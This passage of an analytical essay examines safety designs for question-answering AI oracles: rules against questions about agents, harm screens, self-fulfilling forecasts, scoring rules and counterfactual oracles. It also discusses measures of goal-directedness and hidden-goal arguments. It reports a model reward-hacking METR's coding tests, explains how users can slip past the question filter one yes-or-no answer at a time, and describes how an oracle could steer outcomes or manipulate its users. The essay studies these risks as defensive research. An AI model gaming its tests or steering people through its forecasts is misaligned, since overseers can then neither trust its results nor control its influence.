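In fact mode, users can still ask factual questions about agents. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what, factually, an expert chemist such as Albert Hofmann would do in the user's position to make LSD. They therefore add a second rule that bars the public from asking about the behaviour of agents. They are optimistic that the two rules may be enough for a safe public interface, with another copy of the system filtering out the forbidden questions and any others likely to cause significant harm.

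A literal reading of the rule would exclude "Will prices rise?", because prices rise when sellers raise them, and sellers are agents. The same paper lists questions that the Scientist AI ought to answer, including whether a policy will reduce carbon emissions and whether steering left will avoid a child crossing the road. The first depends on what firms and drivers do, and the second depends on which way the child runs. The manager's plain forecast for a second desk also depends on how many people decide to come in. The rule can't have been meant to ban all of these, so it must cover something narrower than every question whose answer depends on agents.

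A ban might cover only questions that mention what agents will do, such as "Will patients take this drug?" A hospital pharmacist has good reason to ask that. The answer might be that 70 per cent will finish the course. Some patients stop because of side effects, some because of the cost and some because they forget. The percentage combines all these cases and doesn't help any of the patients get what they want. A ban on such questions would therefore withhold a lot of useful information and do very little to keep goal-seeking out of the AI.

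"What does the law require?" is harder. If a statute sets how many years hospitals must keep records, the statute contains the answer. But the manager may want to know whether starting the clock later counts as falsifying those records. If no court has ruled on that, her lawyer would try to forecast what a judge would decide. This forecast reproduces the choice of an agent applying a standard, just as the forecast about the expert manager does. If the AI refused to answer, it would withhold information that might make her drop the idea.

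A more promising rule would allow answers that report what people do, but not answers that reveal how someone would choose to achieve a goal. It would allow the forecasts about prices and patients and exclude the question about the chemist. It would also allow the legal question, since the manager would learn her legal position from the judge's ruling, not how to get something.

Unfortunately, users can get around this line in small steps. If the manager has twenty possible changes, she can ask "Would an expert make this change?" about each one in turn, telling the oracle the answers so far. Together, the twenty yes-or-no replies will pick out one package of changes, even though no reply looks like a plan on its own.

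She can also leave the expert out of the question. "Which package gives the lowest recorded wait?" mentions no agent, but the answer is still a plan, and "Which method yields the most LSD?" is at least as useful to a criminal as the question about Hofmann. The ban also doesn't keep agents out of the answers, since the best plan may involve building another AI, as Armstrong warned.

The ban on questions about what an agent would do works better against imitation. It blocks the persuasive memo and the character who makes a new proposal after every refusal. A narrower rule against asking the system to speak or choose as a particular agent would keep most of that benefit while still allowing questions about prices, patients and the law. A rule about agents is the wrong way to restrict dangerous knowledge, because a recipe is equally harmful whether or not the question mentions a chemist.

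### Screening questions for harm

Preventing harm therefore depends mostly on the second copy of the system, which estimates how likely an answer is to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues specify that this copy only estimates what would follow if people saw the first copy's prediction, without changing that prediction. In *Safety from Honesty*, the screen compares the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of harm to the chance of no harm) with and without the answer, and withholds the answer if the difference exceeds a threshold.

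With a threshold of 1, the screen would withhold an answer that raised the risk of some harm from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, a difference of 1.12, or from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, a difference of 1.10. It would release an answer that raised the risk from 30 per cent to 40 per cent, because the difference is only 0.44. The test measures how far an answer multiplies the odds of harm, so it can block a tiny increase in the risk of a rare disaster and allow a much larger increase in the risk of a common problem. That may suit a system meant to prevent catastrophes. But if the later clock made it somewhat more likely that a busy hospital would overlook a dangerously long wait, the screen could well release the answer.

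To estimate the harm, the screen has to predict what the user will do with the answer. That is the kind of question about an agent's behaviour that users may not ask, but the rule applies only to users. *Safety from Honesty* calls for a predictor that models other agents' plans and deceptions, and LawZero expects the Scientist AI to oversee AI agents, which would be hard to do without predicting what they will do. The forecasts withheld from users therefore exist inside the system, and the screen's estimates of harm are only as accurate as its predictions about people. The manager who asks about the clock may be planning to use it or to expose a rival hospital that already has, and the wording of her question doesn't show which.

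Bengio and colleagues require the screen to be at least as capable as the system it checks. In the long run, they intend to train both from scratch on contextualized data. In the short term, they plan to build the screen by fine-tuning an existing language model. They acknowledge that such models, because they are trained to imitate people, could implicitly embody human-like agency. The screen that determines which questions about agents are safe to answer could therefore have that agency itself.

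## Predictions that change what they predict

Even a question that mentions no goal or agent can let an oracle steer events. Suppose the hospital keeps its savings at a local bank, and the manager asks, "What is the chance of a run on the bank this month?" In a bank run, so many depositors withdraw their money at once that the bank may fail. The local newspaper has asked the same oracle the same question and will print the answer. If readers learn that a run is likely, many will withdraw their money, making a run even more likely.

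When announcing a forecast changes the probability of what it forecasts, researchers call this performative prediction, following Perdomo and colleagues (2020). Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use a bank run as an example in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after it is made. If f(p) is the true chance of a run after the newspaper prints p, then p is a fixed point when f(p) = p.

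### Two accurate forecasts of one bank run

In a simple version of the case, depositors stay calm if the newspaper puts the chance of a run below 50 per cent, and the true chance is then 5 per cent. If it prints 50 per cent or more, they panic, and the true chance is 90 per cent. A forecast of 30 per cent would be wrong, because the true chance would then be 5 per cent. Forecasts of 5 per cent and 90 per cent would both be right.

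Now suppose the oracle picks the forecast with the lowest expected log loss, counting the effects of its own announcement. Log loss is the logarithmic score described earlier with the sign reversed, so lower is better. At the two fixed points it comes to

−0.05 ln 0.05 − 0.95 ln 0.95 ≈ 0.20

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33.

The oracle will announce 5 per cent, because the outcome is then easier to predict. This preference comes from the training objective, since the manager didn't ask for a quiet month and nobody told the oracle that bank runs are bad.

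Here the preference happens to suit the depositors. But suppose a second, weaker bank has a 0.2 chance of a run after a low forecast and a 0.95 chance after a high one. The expected losses are 0.50 and 0.20, so the same oracle will announce 95 per cent and probably cause a run that would have been unlikely after a low forecast. When there are two fixed points, expected log loss is lower at the one further from even odds, whichever outcome that makes likely.

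Fornasiere and colleagues' classifier was also scored by log loss, which left it without a preference only because its reports didn't change the frequencies it was reporting. When a system's reports do change those frequencies, log loss rewards the system for making the world more predictable.

An answer in ordinary prose gives an oracle many more ways to influence what happens than a single number does. According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), an oracle with a lot of freedom in its phrasing may well choose words that make its answer come true. *Predicting perverse donors* suggests that a predictor, though it can't act directly, might lead people to do things that nobody had thought of. This could happen only if some of these outcomes were more self-confirming than ordinary ones and the AI could search well enough to find them. The post describes the first condition as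 very hard to judge.

### Which kinds of training reward steering

In Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a machine predicts whatever people ask it to, and the characters argue over whether it will learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. The answer depends largely on how the engineers use the machine's score.

Suppose the engineers train the oracle on old banking records. Its outputs can't change those records, so it can improve its score only by moving its forecasts towards the recorded frequencies. The engineers then publish its forecasts for a while, add the new records and retrain it. If the first published forecast is 30 per cent, bank runs will follow 5 per cent of the time, and later forecasts will settle at 5 per cent. If the first is 60 per cent, later forecasts will settle at 90 per cent.

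Oesterheld and colleagues describe several procedures like this, which hold the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast. Under suitable conditions, they lead to forecasts at or near fixed points, without favouring the more predictable ones. The final forecast depends on arbitrary factors such as the initial forecast. An oracle trained this way could still cause a run at the weaker bank, but it wouldn't have chosen its forecast to produce that or any other effect.

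The engineers might instead publish forecasts from many versions of the oracle, each in a different town, and keep the versions with the lowest loss. For banks like the first one, versions that announce 5 per cent will beat versions that announce 90. This rewards steering even if no version models depositors. To avoid this, the engineers could train only on forecasts that they had kept secret until they knew the outcome. A very capable system might still work out from general knowledge that published forecasts can fulfil themselves, but the training would not have rewarded it for using that fact.

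An oracle has more to gain from influencing the world when it is scored over a long period. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that an oracle whose only goal is to minimise future prediction error has an implicit incentive to control the world and to manipulate its users into asking questions with more predictable answers. The oracle described earlier, which maximises its long-term accuracy, has the same incentive to control the world. If training scores only the bank forecast, the manager's next question doesn't affect the score, but an oracle scored on a whole year of answers would do better if she stopped asking about bank runs and asked how many beds the hospital has.

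The argument is sound for a system that chooses its answers to minimise future error, but it doesn't show that training on old records produces such a system. Bengio and colleagues also plan to give the Scientist AI no memory between queries, so that two identical queries get the same answer. This would make it harder for the system to pursue a plan across answers, although they acknowledge that a hidden agent might piece together its situation from clues in the questions.

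### Forecasts that are slightly wrong

In the bank example, the best-scoring forecast is at least accurate, because depositors react only when the forecast crosses one half. Suppose instead that the manager posts the oracle's forecast of a staff shortage on Saturday, and that the more likely a shortage looks, the more nurses call in sick. Each extra percentage point in the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the true chance:

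f(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p.

The only fixed point is 30 per cent. Suppose the oracle minimises the Brier penalty, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a shortage as 1 and no shortage as 0. Its best forecast is about 23 per cent, which makes the true chance of a shortage about 29 per cent. Lowering the forecast slightly from 30 per cent barely reduces accuracy, and it makes shortages rarer and so easier to predict. The expected penalty falls only from 0.210 to 0.207, but an oracle that minimises it will still choose the lower forecast.

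Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if forecasts affect outcomes smoothly, then under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the probabilities that result from making it. In their simulations of 948 random problems with five possible outcomes each, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers. These were toy problems in which forecasts often had a lot of influence, so a typical real forecast may be distorted less.

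### Changing the scoring rule

A natural response is to look for a better scoring rule. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no questions, a suitable rule can make the error arbitrarily small if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts influence outcomes. However, the rule must penalize mistakes at some probabilities vastly more than the same mistakes at others. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near one half. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, they prove that no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small in this way.

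*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes scoring the forecaster only on an estimate of the divergence, which measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. Expected log loss is the sum of this divergence and a second term that measures how unpredictable the outcome is. The divergence is zero at every fixed point, so the oracle's preference for a quiet month at the first bank comes entirely from the second term, which the proposed score leaves out.

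Such an estimate needs more than one outcome. If the same forecast has two independent outcomes, the product of the two gaps between forecast and outcome equals, on average, the squared error of the forecast. A hospital that forecasts each patient's chance of a long wait gets many outcomes from one forecast, though the waits of patients who arrive on the same night are hardly independent. A forecast of whether a bank will have a run that month gets only one outcome. Even with a perfect estimate, this score would only make the oracle indifferent between 5 and 90 per cent, so somebody would still have to choose between them.

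Some questions have no fixed point, so any forecast becomes wrong once it is published. Suppose people avoid the emergency department if the newspaper says it will probably be overcrowded, which cuts the chance of overcrowding to 10 per cent. If the newspaper says it probably won't be, they come in as usual and the chance is 80 per cent. Boeken and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts here, such as the chance of overcrowding if 200 people come and the chance if 300 come. These stay correct whatever the newspaper prints, as long as the forecast affects overcrowding only through the number of people who come, and nothing else affects both that number and overcrowding. But the manager still won't know how many people to expect.

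If the forecast affects the outcome only through the manager's decision, she can remove the self-reference by asking for one forecast per option, as in her earlier table. The oracle may still gain from a false answer. Suppose she has ruled out the later clock and will choose whichever of the other two changes is more likely to get the recorded wait below an hour. The true chances are 16 per cent with nurses and 2.3 per cent with the second desk. If the oracle reports both correctly, she hires nurses, and its expected log loss is 0.44. If it reports 1 per cent for the nurses and the correct figure for the desk, she opens the desk, and its expected loss is 0.11. The false forecast adds nothing to the oracle's loss, because she never hires the nurses and nobody finds out what would have happened if she had.

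Boeken and colleagues prove that standard scoring rules cannot in general prevent this. For decisions like the manager's, their solution is to restore honesty by aligning the forecaster's score with the decision maker's utility. That seems sensible for a human consultant, but an oracle would have to be trained on how well things turned out for the manager, which would give it the kind of goal its designers wanted to keep out. Another remedy, which Oesterheld and colleagues credit to Chen and others, is for the decision maker to sometimes choose at random, so that every forecast has a chance of being tested. The hospital would then sometimes make a change it expected to be worse.

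### An answer that nobody reads

Another approach is to prevent the effects of people reading an answer from influencing its score. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle. A separate mechanism occasionally erases an answer at random before anyone sees it, and the oracle is scored only on the erased answers. It therefore chooses every answer as if nobody would read it.

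Suppose the mechanism erases one forecast in ten before anyone reads it and scores only those forecasts. If the chance of a run is 10 per cent when the newspaper prints no forecast, the oracle gets its best score by answering 10 per cent. A printed forecast of 90 per cent would start a run, but that wouldn't improve the oracle's score, because depositors never see the forecasts that are scored. This works only if training scores each answer separately. Otherwise the oracle could use an answer that people do read to make the next erased question easier to answer.

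The answer may be wrong for the world in which people read it. At the first bank, the newspaper prints 10 per cent and the true chance falls to 5. The error is larger for the overcrowding forecast. If the chance without a forecast is 80 per cent, the oracle answers 80, people stay away and the chance falls to 10. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* regards such answers as desirable when users ask about risks, because those users want a warning that helps prevent the predicted harm. But a manager who called in extra staff because of the 80 per cent forecast would probably not need them.

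Erasing answers can also fail to remove their influence. Depositors who expect a forecast every Monday may take its absence as bad news. If several newspapers use separate oracles and erase answers on different days, each oracle learns from days when the others' forecasts are still published, and together they may learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which answers are erased only inside the model that the system uses to choose them. Users never lose an answer to erasure, but the system has to predict accurately how people would behave without one.

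Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information an answer can carry, which leaves little room for manipulative phrasing. It doesn't remove the oracle's preference between forecasts in the bank example, because an oracle that could answer only "5 per cent" or "90 per cent" could still choose between the same two forecasts.

### One correct answer per question

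Bengio and colleagues want every query to have exactly one correct answer, because an AI with a hidden goal could use any choice among correct answers to pursue it. The manager's question about the bank fails this test because it doesn't specify what depositors will have read. It would pass if she added that they have read nothing, or a particular number.

Impossible premises create the same freedom. A conditional probability is a ratio:

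p(run given premise) = p(run and premise) / p(premise).

If the premise is impossible, both numbers on the right are zero, and any answer x satisfies x × 0 = 0. For example, if the manager asks how likely a run is in a month when the bank is both open and closed every day, the oracle can give any figure without a penalty in training. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to exclude inconsistent questions.

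The same problem can affect their earlier remedy, which is to ask about a world where the system's answer has no influence. They warn that the conditional probability is undefined if that assumption contradicts the training data. If the newspaper prints every forecast in the data, "nobody reads this one" may have a probability of zero. Actually erasing some forecasts before anyone reads them would help, because it would give the assumption a positive probability.

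Very rare erasures would not help much. Suppose training determines the probability of "a run and an erased forecast" only to within 0.001. If the mechanism erases half the forecasts, dividing by 0.5 leaves the answer uncertain by 0.2 percentage points either way. If it erases one in a hundred, dividing by 0.01 raises the uncertainty to 10 points, which is as large as the answer.

### What if the answer were q?

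LawZero's consequence invariance rule is meant to prevent steering from the start by keeping any signal about the effects of the system's answers out of training. Fornasiere and colleagues require the estimator and every update to it to be the same for any utility function someone might have over those effects. This rules out training on the results of published forecasts. It also rules out objectives that reward expected future accuracy, the kind Genewein and colleagues worry about.

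The rule leaves a dilemma. An estimator that ignores the influence of its own answers will make systematic errors, but one that accounts for that influence may have an incentive to pick the answer that makes itself true. Fornasiere and colleagues respond by training the estimator only on questions of the form "I know you may give a different answer, but what would be the probability of a run if you were to output q?" for different values of q.

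At the first bank, the correct answer is 5 per cent for every q below one half and 90 per cent for every other q. The estimator now describes how depositors would react to each possible forecast, and there is one correct answer for each, whichever forecast it actually outputs. The two fixed points, 5 and 90 per cent, are then easy to find.

The estimator still has to get these values right, and Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that ensuring this is an open problem. The newspaper prints only one number, so nobody observes what would have happened if it had printed a different one. Old newspapers help somewhat, but they will have printed high forecasts mostly when banks were already in trouble, so they can mislead in the same way as the hospital records on second desks. Printing numbers at random would give better evidence, but it would also start some bank runs.

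Someone also has to choose between the fixed points. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the prediction that commits the least about the future. Such a rule will sometimes choose a harmful forecast by accident. If committing the least means being nearest to even odds, the rule picks 90 per cent at the first bank, because 90 is 40 points from even odds and 5 is 45 points away. The oracle would then cause a run without preferring one. At the weaker bank, the same rule picks 20 per cent over 95, and 20 leads to the better outcome.

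The harm screen described earlier could stop the forecast of 90 per cent. Without any forecast, the chance of a run at the first bank is 10 per cent, so printing 90 would raise the log-odds of a run by about 4.4, far above the screen's example threshold of 1. But readers who know about the screen may take a missing forecast as a warning and withdraw their money anyway.

The newspaper's editor could make the choice herself if the oracle gave her both fixed points and what would follow from printing each. She would surely print 5 per cent, because she doesn't want a run. The forecast would be accurate, and the preference behind it would be hers. She couldn't safely print everything the oracle gave her, though, because the oracle worked out how depositors would react to a single number, and they might react differently if they also read that a forecast of 90 per cent would come true.

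## Whether a system that answers badly can still pursue a goal

In most of the examples so far, the oracle has known what it was talking about. A real one will also make mistakes, because its data are thin or its computing time is short. It might seem that an oracle that is often wrong must be too clumsy to pursue anything. But accuracy is how well a system's outputs match the world, whereas goal-directedness is how far they favour some outcomes over others. A system can have either without the other:

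| | Favours no outcome | Favours an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | A good weather model | A strong chess engine |
| Inaccurate | A stopped clock | A thermostat with a faulty sensor |

If someone sets the thermostat to 20 degrees but its sensor reads three degrees too high, it will hold the room at 17. Its reading is wrong all day, yet if a window blows open, it turns the heating up until the room is back at 17. The stopped clock is wrong too, but it doesn't respond to anything that happens in the room.

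### Errors that lean one way

Suppose the hospital manager asks an adviser for 100 forecasts. Each compares how many minutes of waiting would be saved by equipment from Northgate and from a rival supplier. The adviser gets 60 of them badly wrong.

If 30 of the errors favour Northgate and 30 favour the rival, they will roughly cancel out over many purchases. The manager wastes money, but neither supplier gains much. If 55 of the errors favour Northgate, it will win many orders it should have lost, and the adviser behaves as if it served Northgate. The error rate is 60 per cent in both cases, so counting errors alone would not distinguish them. Chance is unlikely to explain the second pattern. If every error were equally likely to favour either supplier, 55 or more of the 60 would favour Northgate about five times in a trillion.

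Northgate may have paid for the adviser. But the adviser may instead have learned from Northgate's brochures, or from hospitals that published their successes with Northgate but not their failures. In that case, it would have a fixed bias without trying to get Northgate more orders.

### Telling a goal from a fixed bias

The most useful test is to change the circumstances so that the same errors have a different effect. Suppose the manager announces that she will do the opposite of whatever the adviser recommends. An adviser with a fixed bias will keep praising Northgate and lose it orders, while one that pursues Northgate's sales will start praising the rival.

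Bengio's definition of agency in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) fits this test. He counts an AI as agentic if it robustly brings about its goals, despite chance and even opponents. The thermostat meets this definition to a small degree because it compensates for the open window.

The test works only if the adviser knows about the manager's new rule. Even then, an adviser might want to sell for Northgate but not be capable enough to see that it should now praise the rival. So a lean that adapts to the rule is good evidence of a goal, but a lean that stays the same is weaker evidence that the adviser has no goal.

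The manager could narrow down the cause further by swapping the suppliers' names in the data. If the praise follows the name, the adviser has probably picked up an association with the word "Northgate". She could also ask for forecasts that nobody will use to make purchases. A bias from brochures should appear in those as well, whereas a goal-seeking system that can tell which forecasts affect purchases would not further its goal by distorting the others.

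An accuracy test can fail to detect goal-seeking even when the forecasts are perfect. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives the example of a number that moves one step left or right each turn, where any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent for "right" makes itself true. A predictor that always announces 75 per cent is accurate, and the number drifts to the right for ever. Another predictor might announce 75 per cent whenever the number is below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it is above. It is just as accurate but, unlike the first, it steers towards a target, keeping the number near 10 and bringing it back if something knocks it away.

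The paper uses the example to show what its strict form of consequence invariance excludes. Left and right are mirror images here, so a predictor that meets the condition must treat them alike, and any pull towards 10 on one side requires an equal pull towards −10 on the other. This rules out both predictors. The paper acknowledges that the condition still allows a predictor that steers the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

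### The best-looking of a hundred plans

Random errors can also produce a bias when someone picks the answer that looks best. Suppose 100 packages of changes would each save exactly 10 minutes, and the oracle's forecast for each is off by a random amount that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1 minute. The manager will pick the package with the highest forecast, which will be about 12.5 minutes on average, but she will save only 10. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. With ten packages, the highest forecast is too high by about 1.5 minutes on average, and with a thousand, by about 3.2.

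In this example the curse only disappoints the manager, since all the packages are equally good. It does more harm when the oracle predicts some packages less accurately than others. Suppose 50 familiar packages each save 10 minutes, with forecast errors of 1 minute as before, and 50 untried ones each save only 5, with errors of 4 minutes. The highest forecast will be about 12 minutes among the familiar packages and about 14 among the untried ones. More than four times in five, the manager will choose an untried package and save 5 minutes instead of 10.

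The oracle has no preference for novelty, though someone who watched this for a few years might conclude that it did. Its errors on each package are as likely to be too low as too high. The apparent preference comes from searching for the highest forecast, which favours overestimates, much as best-of-n selection favours whatever the scorer overrates. An oracle can largely correct for this by moving each forecast towards what is typical for packages of that kind, and moving it further when the evidence is poor. A calibrated predictor would do this anyway. The correction wouldn't remove a bias towards Northgate if the typical value were already biased the same way.

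### What formal measures say of a clumsy pursuer

Researchers have tried to measure whether a system behaves as if it had a goal. In 2018, Orseau and colleagues proposed calculating the probability that a system is an "agent" rather than a "device". *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes the method as reasoning backwards from behaviour to the goals that might explain it. The method follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that calling something an agent is justified to the extent that it helps predict what that thing does. Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds.

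A simplified version shows how it would treat the Northgate adviser. Suppose the adviser is either a device that recommends Northgate 90 per cent of the time whatever happens, or an agent that 90 per cent of the time makes whichever recommendation will get Northgate the order. As long as the manager follows the advice, both hypotheses predict the same behaviour, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Once she starts doing the opposite, ten more recommendations may be enough to tell them apart. If eight of them are for the rival, the odds shift by a factor of 9⁶, or about 530,000, in favour of the agent.

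A system that pursues a goal clumsily takes longer to identify as an agent. Suppose it makes the recommendation that helps Northgate only 60 per cent of the time, and the alternative is a device that tosses a coin. An observer would need about 150 recommendations on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the system is an agent, compared with about eight for a system that makes the helpful recommendation 90 per cent of the time. An observer who considers only competent agents will miss the clumsy one altogether.

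MacDermott and colleagues (2024) ask how well one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is optimising a particular utility function. In their measure, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness, the predictions come from a rule that makes an action more likely the more useful it is, with one adjustable number for how strongly usefulness counts. The score is the improvement over guessing at random, measured in logarithms. With two possible recommendations, and a system that makes the one that helps Northgate a fraction f of the time, the score is

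ln 2 + f ln f + (1 − f) ln(1 − f).

This is 0.69 if the system always helps Northgate, 0.37 if it does so 90 per cent of the time, 0.02 at 60 per cent, and zero at 50. So a system that pursues the goal clumsily can score close to zero.

The score also depends on which cases it is measured over. If the manager always follows the advice, an adviser that always praises Northgate scores the full 0.69. If she follows the advice in half the cases and does the opposite in the other half, constant praise helps Northgate only half the time and scores zero, while an adviser that adapts to her rule still scores 0.69.

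Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such a measure confuses having a goal with being able to reach it. In the standard illustration, a mouse in a grid is goal-directed if it keeps moving towards a piece of cheese rather than wandering at random. But if there is no cheese, a mouse searching for it as hard as it can may look the same as one with no interest in cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero to every behaviour in such a grid, since nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese. An adviser whose forecasts nobody read would also score zero for promoting Northgate, whatever it might do once someone started reading them.

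Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a method published by Everitt and colleagues in 2025 may help. It first tests what a system can do in controlled conditions, then compares its behaviour on the task with the best that a system of that ability could do. Suppose the clumsy adviser can work out what would help Northgate in only one case in five and has to guess in the rest. The best it could score is 60 per cent, so if it scored that, it would count as fully goal-directed. This seems the right result for safety purposes, because the same adviser could be much more effective with more computing power. But the method relies on the system showing its full ability in the first test, which is hard to check. In Rajcic and Søgaard's example, two mice race for the cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, the other can't easily tell whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

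They also point out that observers have to choose how to describe the goal. The mouse may want this cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and its path through one grid fits all three. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score only reflects how well a particular model fits a particular system.

That conclusion is probably right, but it matters less to the manager than it first appears. She needs to predict what the adviser will do if she changes suppliers or starts to distrust it. A score for one stated goal, measured under several conditions, can help her do that, even if other descriptions of the goal fit equally well. Still, the critique means that a low score for one goal cannot show that the system has no goals.

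Looking inside the system might avoid these problems, but the results so far are mixed. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and a classifier could not identify a network's task from its weights. Xu and Rivera examined the internal activity of language models. They fine-tuned some on a single random word-piece in each text and others on every word-piece, as a rough stand-in for the difference between distant and immediate rewards. Their classifier could distinguish the two kinds, even for models fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems. Neither result is much evidence about hidden goals. The first study used very simple networks and examined only their raw weights, and in the second, a model trained on fewer word-pieces doesn't necessarily have a more distant goal.

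### Failing the task and passing the test

The best-known older example of a competent system with the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a computer game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping the obstacles skilfully. It had become much worse at collecting the coin but reached the end as often as before. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

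In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on a far more capable system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. From the results, METR estimates a "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time. When a model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, METR normally counts the attempt as a failure.

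Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours. When METR counted the same attempts as successes, it rose to over 270 hours. R&D World reported that excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

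The first two figures describe the same behaviour and differ by a factor of more than 20. Someone who saw only the lower one might take many of the failures for a lack of skill, although in those runs the model had found another way to get a pass. Similarly, starting the clock later at the hospital does nothing to get patients treated sooner but is very effective at lowering the recorded wait.

METR could count only the cheating it detected, and OpenAI had to review and approve the report before publication. A high cheating rate also doesn't show that the model was pursuing a pass in the strong sense. Loopholes differ between tasks, so exploiting them takes some adaptation, but a proper test would check whether the model stopped cheating when cheating no longer helped it pass.

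The more important limit for a question-answering system is that GPT-5.6 Sol isn't a pure predictor. METR ran it as an agent with tools, and its training included reinforcement learning, which could easily teach a model to pursue the score. The report therefore shows how apparent failure can hide a goal, but it leaves open whether a system trained only to predict would acquire one.

### Could an honest learner pick up a hidden aim?

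No real predictor can consider every theory or learn perfectly from its data. It could go wrong by relying on a theory that contains an agent, or because training happened to produce a network whose errors serve a goal.

The Scientist AI's penalty on longer theories is meant to keep theories with hidden agents improbable. Ten extra bits reduce a theory's initial probability by a factor of 1,024. Suppose a theory of the world with no hidden agent takes 1,000 bits, and a rival theory adds ten bits describing an agent that will falsify the answers on some important day. Until that day both theories predict the data equally well, so the evidence doesn't change the odds between them. The rival keeps about one thousandth of the probability, and can shift any answer by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

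This calculation assumes that a hidden aim is an addition to an honest theory. In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave reasons to doubt that. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which develops his argument, concerns an idealised predictor that considers every possible computer program and gives shorter ones more weight. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Some very short programs describe whole universes with simple laws, and in some of those universes intelligent beings evolve. Nobody has to spend any bits on the beings' goals, because the goals arise from the laws.
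2. Some of those beings might realise that a predictor elsewhere is weighing up programs, including the one that describes their universe.
3. They could then arrange for part of their universe to produce a stream of data that matches what the predictor observes, so that the predictor comes to trust their program.
4. Once it did, they could alter the stream at a moment that mattered to them.

If the program for their universe, together with directions for finding the stream in it, took 990 bits, it would be 1,024 times more probable than the honest theory, so the penalty on length would favour the hidden aim. The argument depends on whether the program and directions really could be shorter than the honest theory. Nobody can calculate this, because no one knows how long either program would be.

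The beings have to understand the predictor's reasoning well enough to control it, using much less computing power than the reasoning itself takes. A sceptic quoted in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* doubts that this is possible. The reply there is that such gaps in computing power are very common, because almost every problem can be solved by both fast and slow methods. That may be true in general without being true of this problem.

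A trained network could not run a simulated universe because it would not have enough computing power. Christiano's argument therefore applies more to an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power than to an oracle anyone could build. It is still a difficulty for a design whose justification depends partly on what happens as computing power grows.

*Safety from Honesty* replies that a predictor can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. If a theory with such an agent came to dominate, people could discover this by asking the predictor to explain the data. The theory would also forecast the harm the agent would do, so the screen for harmful answers would withhold more of them. These checks work well if the agent appears in the theory as part of the world, like a criminal in a detective's account of a case, but less well against Christiano's beings, because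 they would produce the theory's forecasts, including those of harm.

### Rare predictors and what training finds

The other danger is that training produces a bad network even though the ideal predictor would be honest. Bengio argues that this is very unlikely, because predictors that steer towards a goal fill a tiny part of the space of all predictors. He compares them with winning strategies in the board game Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough, and a player needs about 100 good moves in a row, random play wins with probability

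0.01^100 = 10^−200.

*Safety from Honesty* has a similar example, in which the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrongly approved replies for each user, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. The paper calls this figure illustrative, and its theorem doesn't assume independence.

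That figure depends on the errors being independent, though. A Go program finds 100 good moves with one short search procedure, and people have written many such procedures. Similarly, a single false belief, such as "agreeing with a user never does harm", could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a million held that belief, the dangerous share would be at least one in a million, which is still small but far larger than 10^−20,000.

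The theorem itself is more careful. It groups predictors into narrow bands with nearly the same training loss, and its bound is

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. If R is 10^−12 and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a billion. If C is 10^12 instead, the bound is 1, so it doesn't limit the chance.

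Dangerous predictors could be rare among random networks and still be a likely result of training, because training doesn't pick networks at random. Networks that write good English are extremely rare among random networks, yet training reliably finds them. The paper's answer to this objection is that training finds good predictors because the loss leads towards them, but the loss doesn't distinguish a dangerous predictor from a harmless one in the same band. Consequence invariance is supposed to guarantee that it doesn't.

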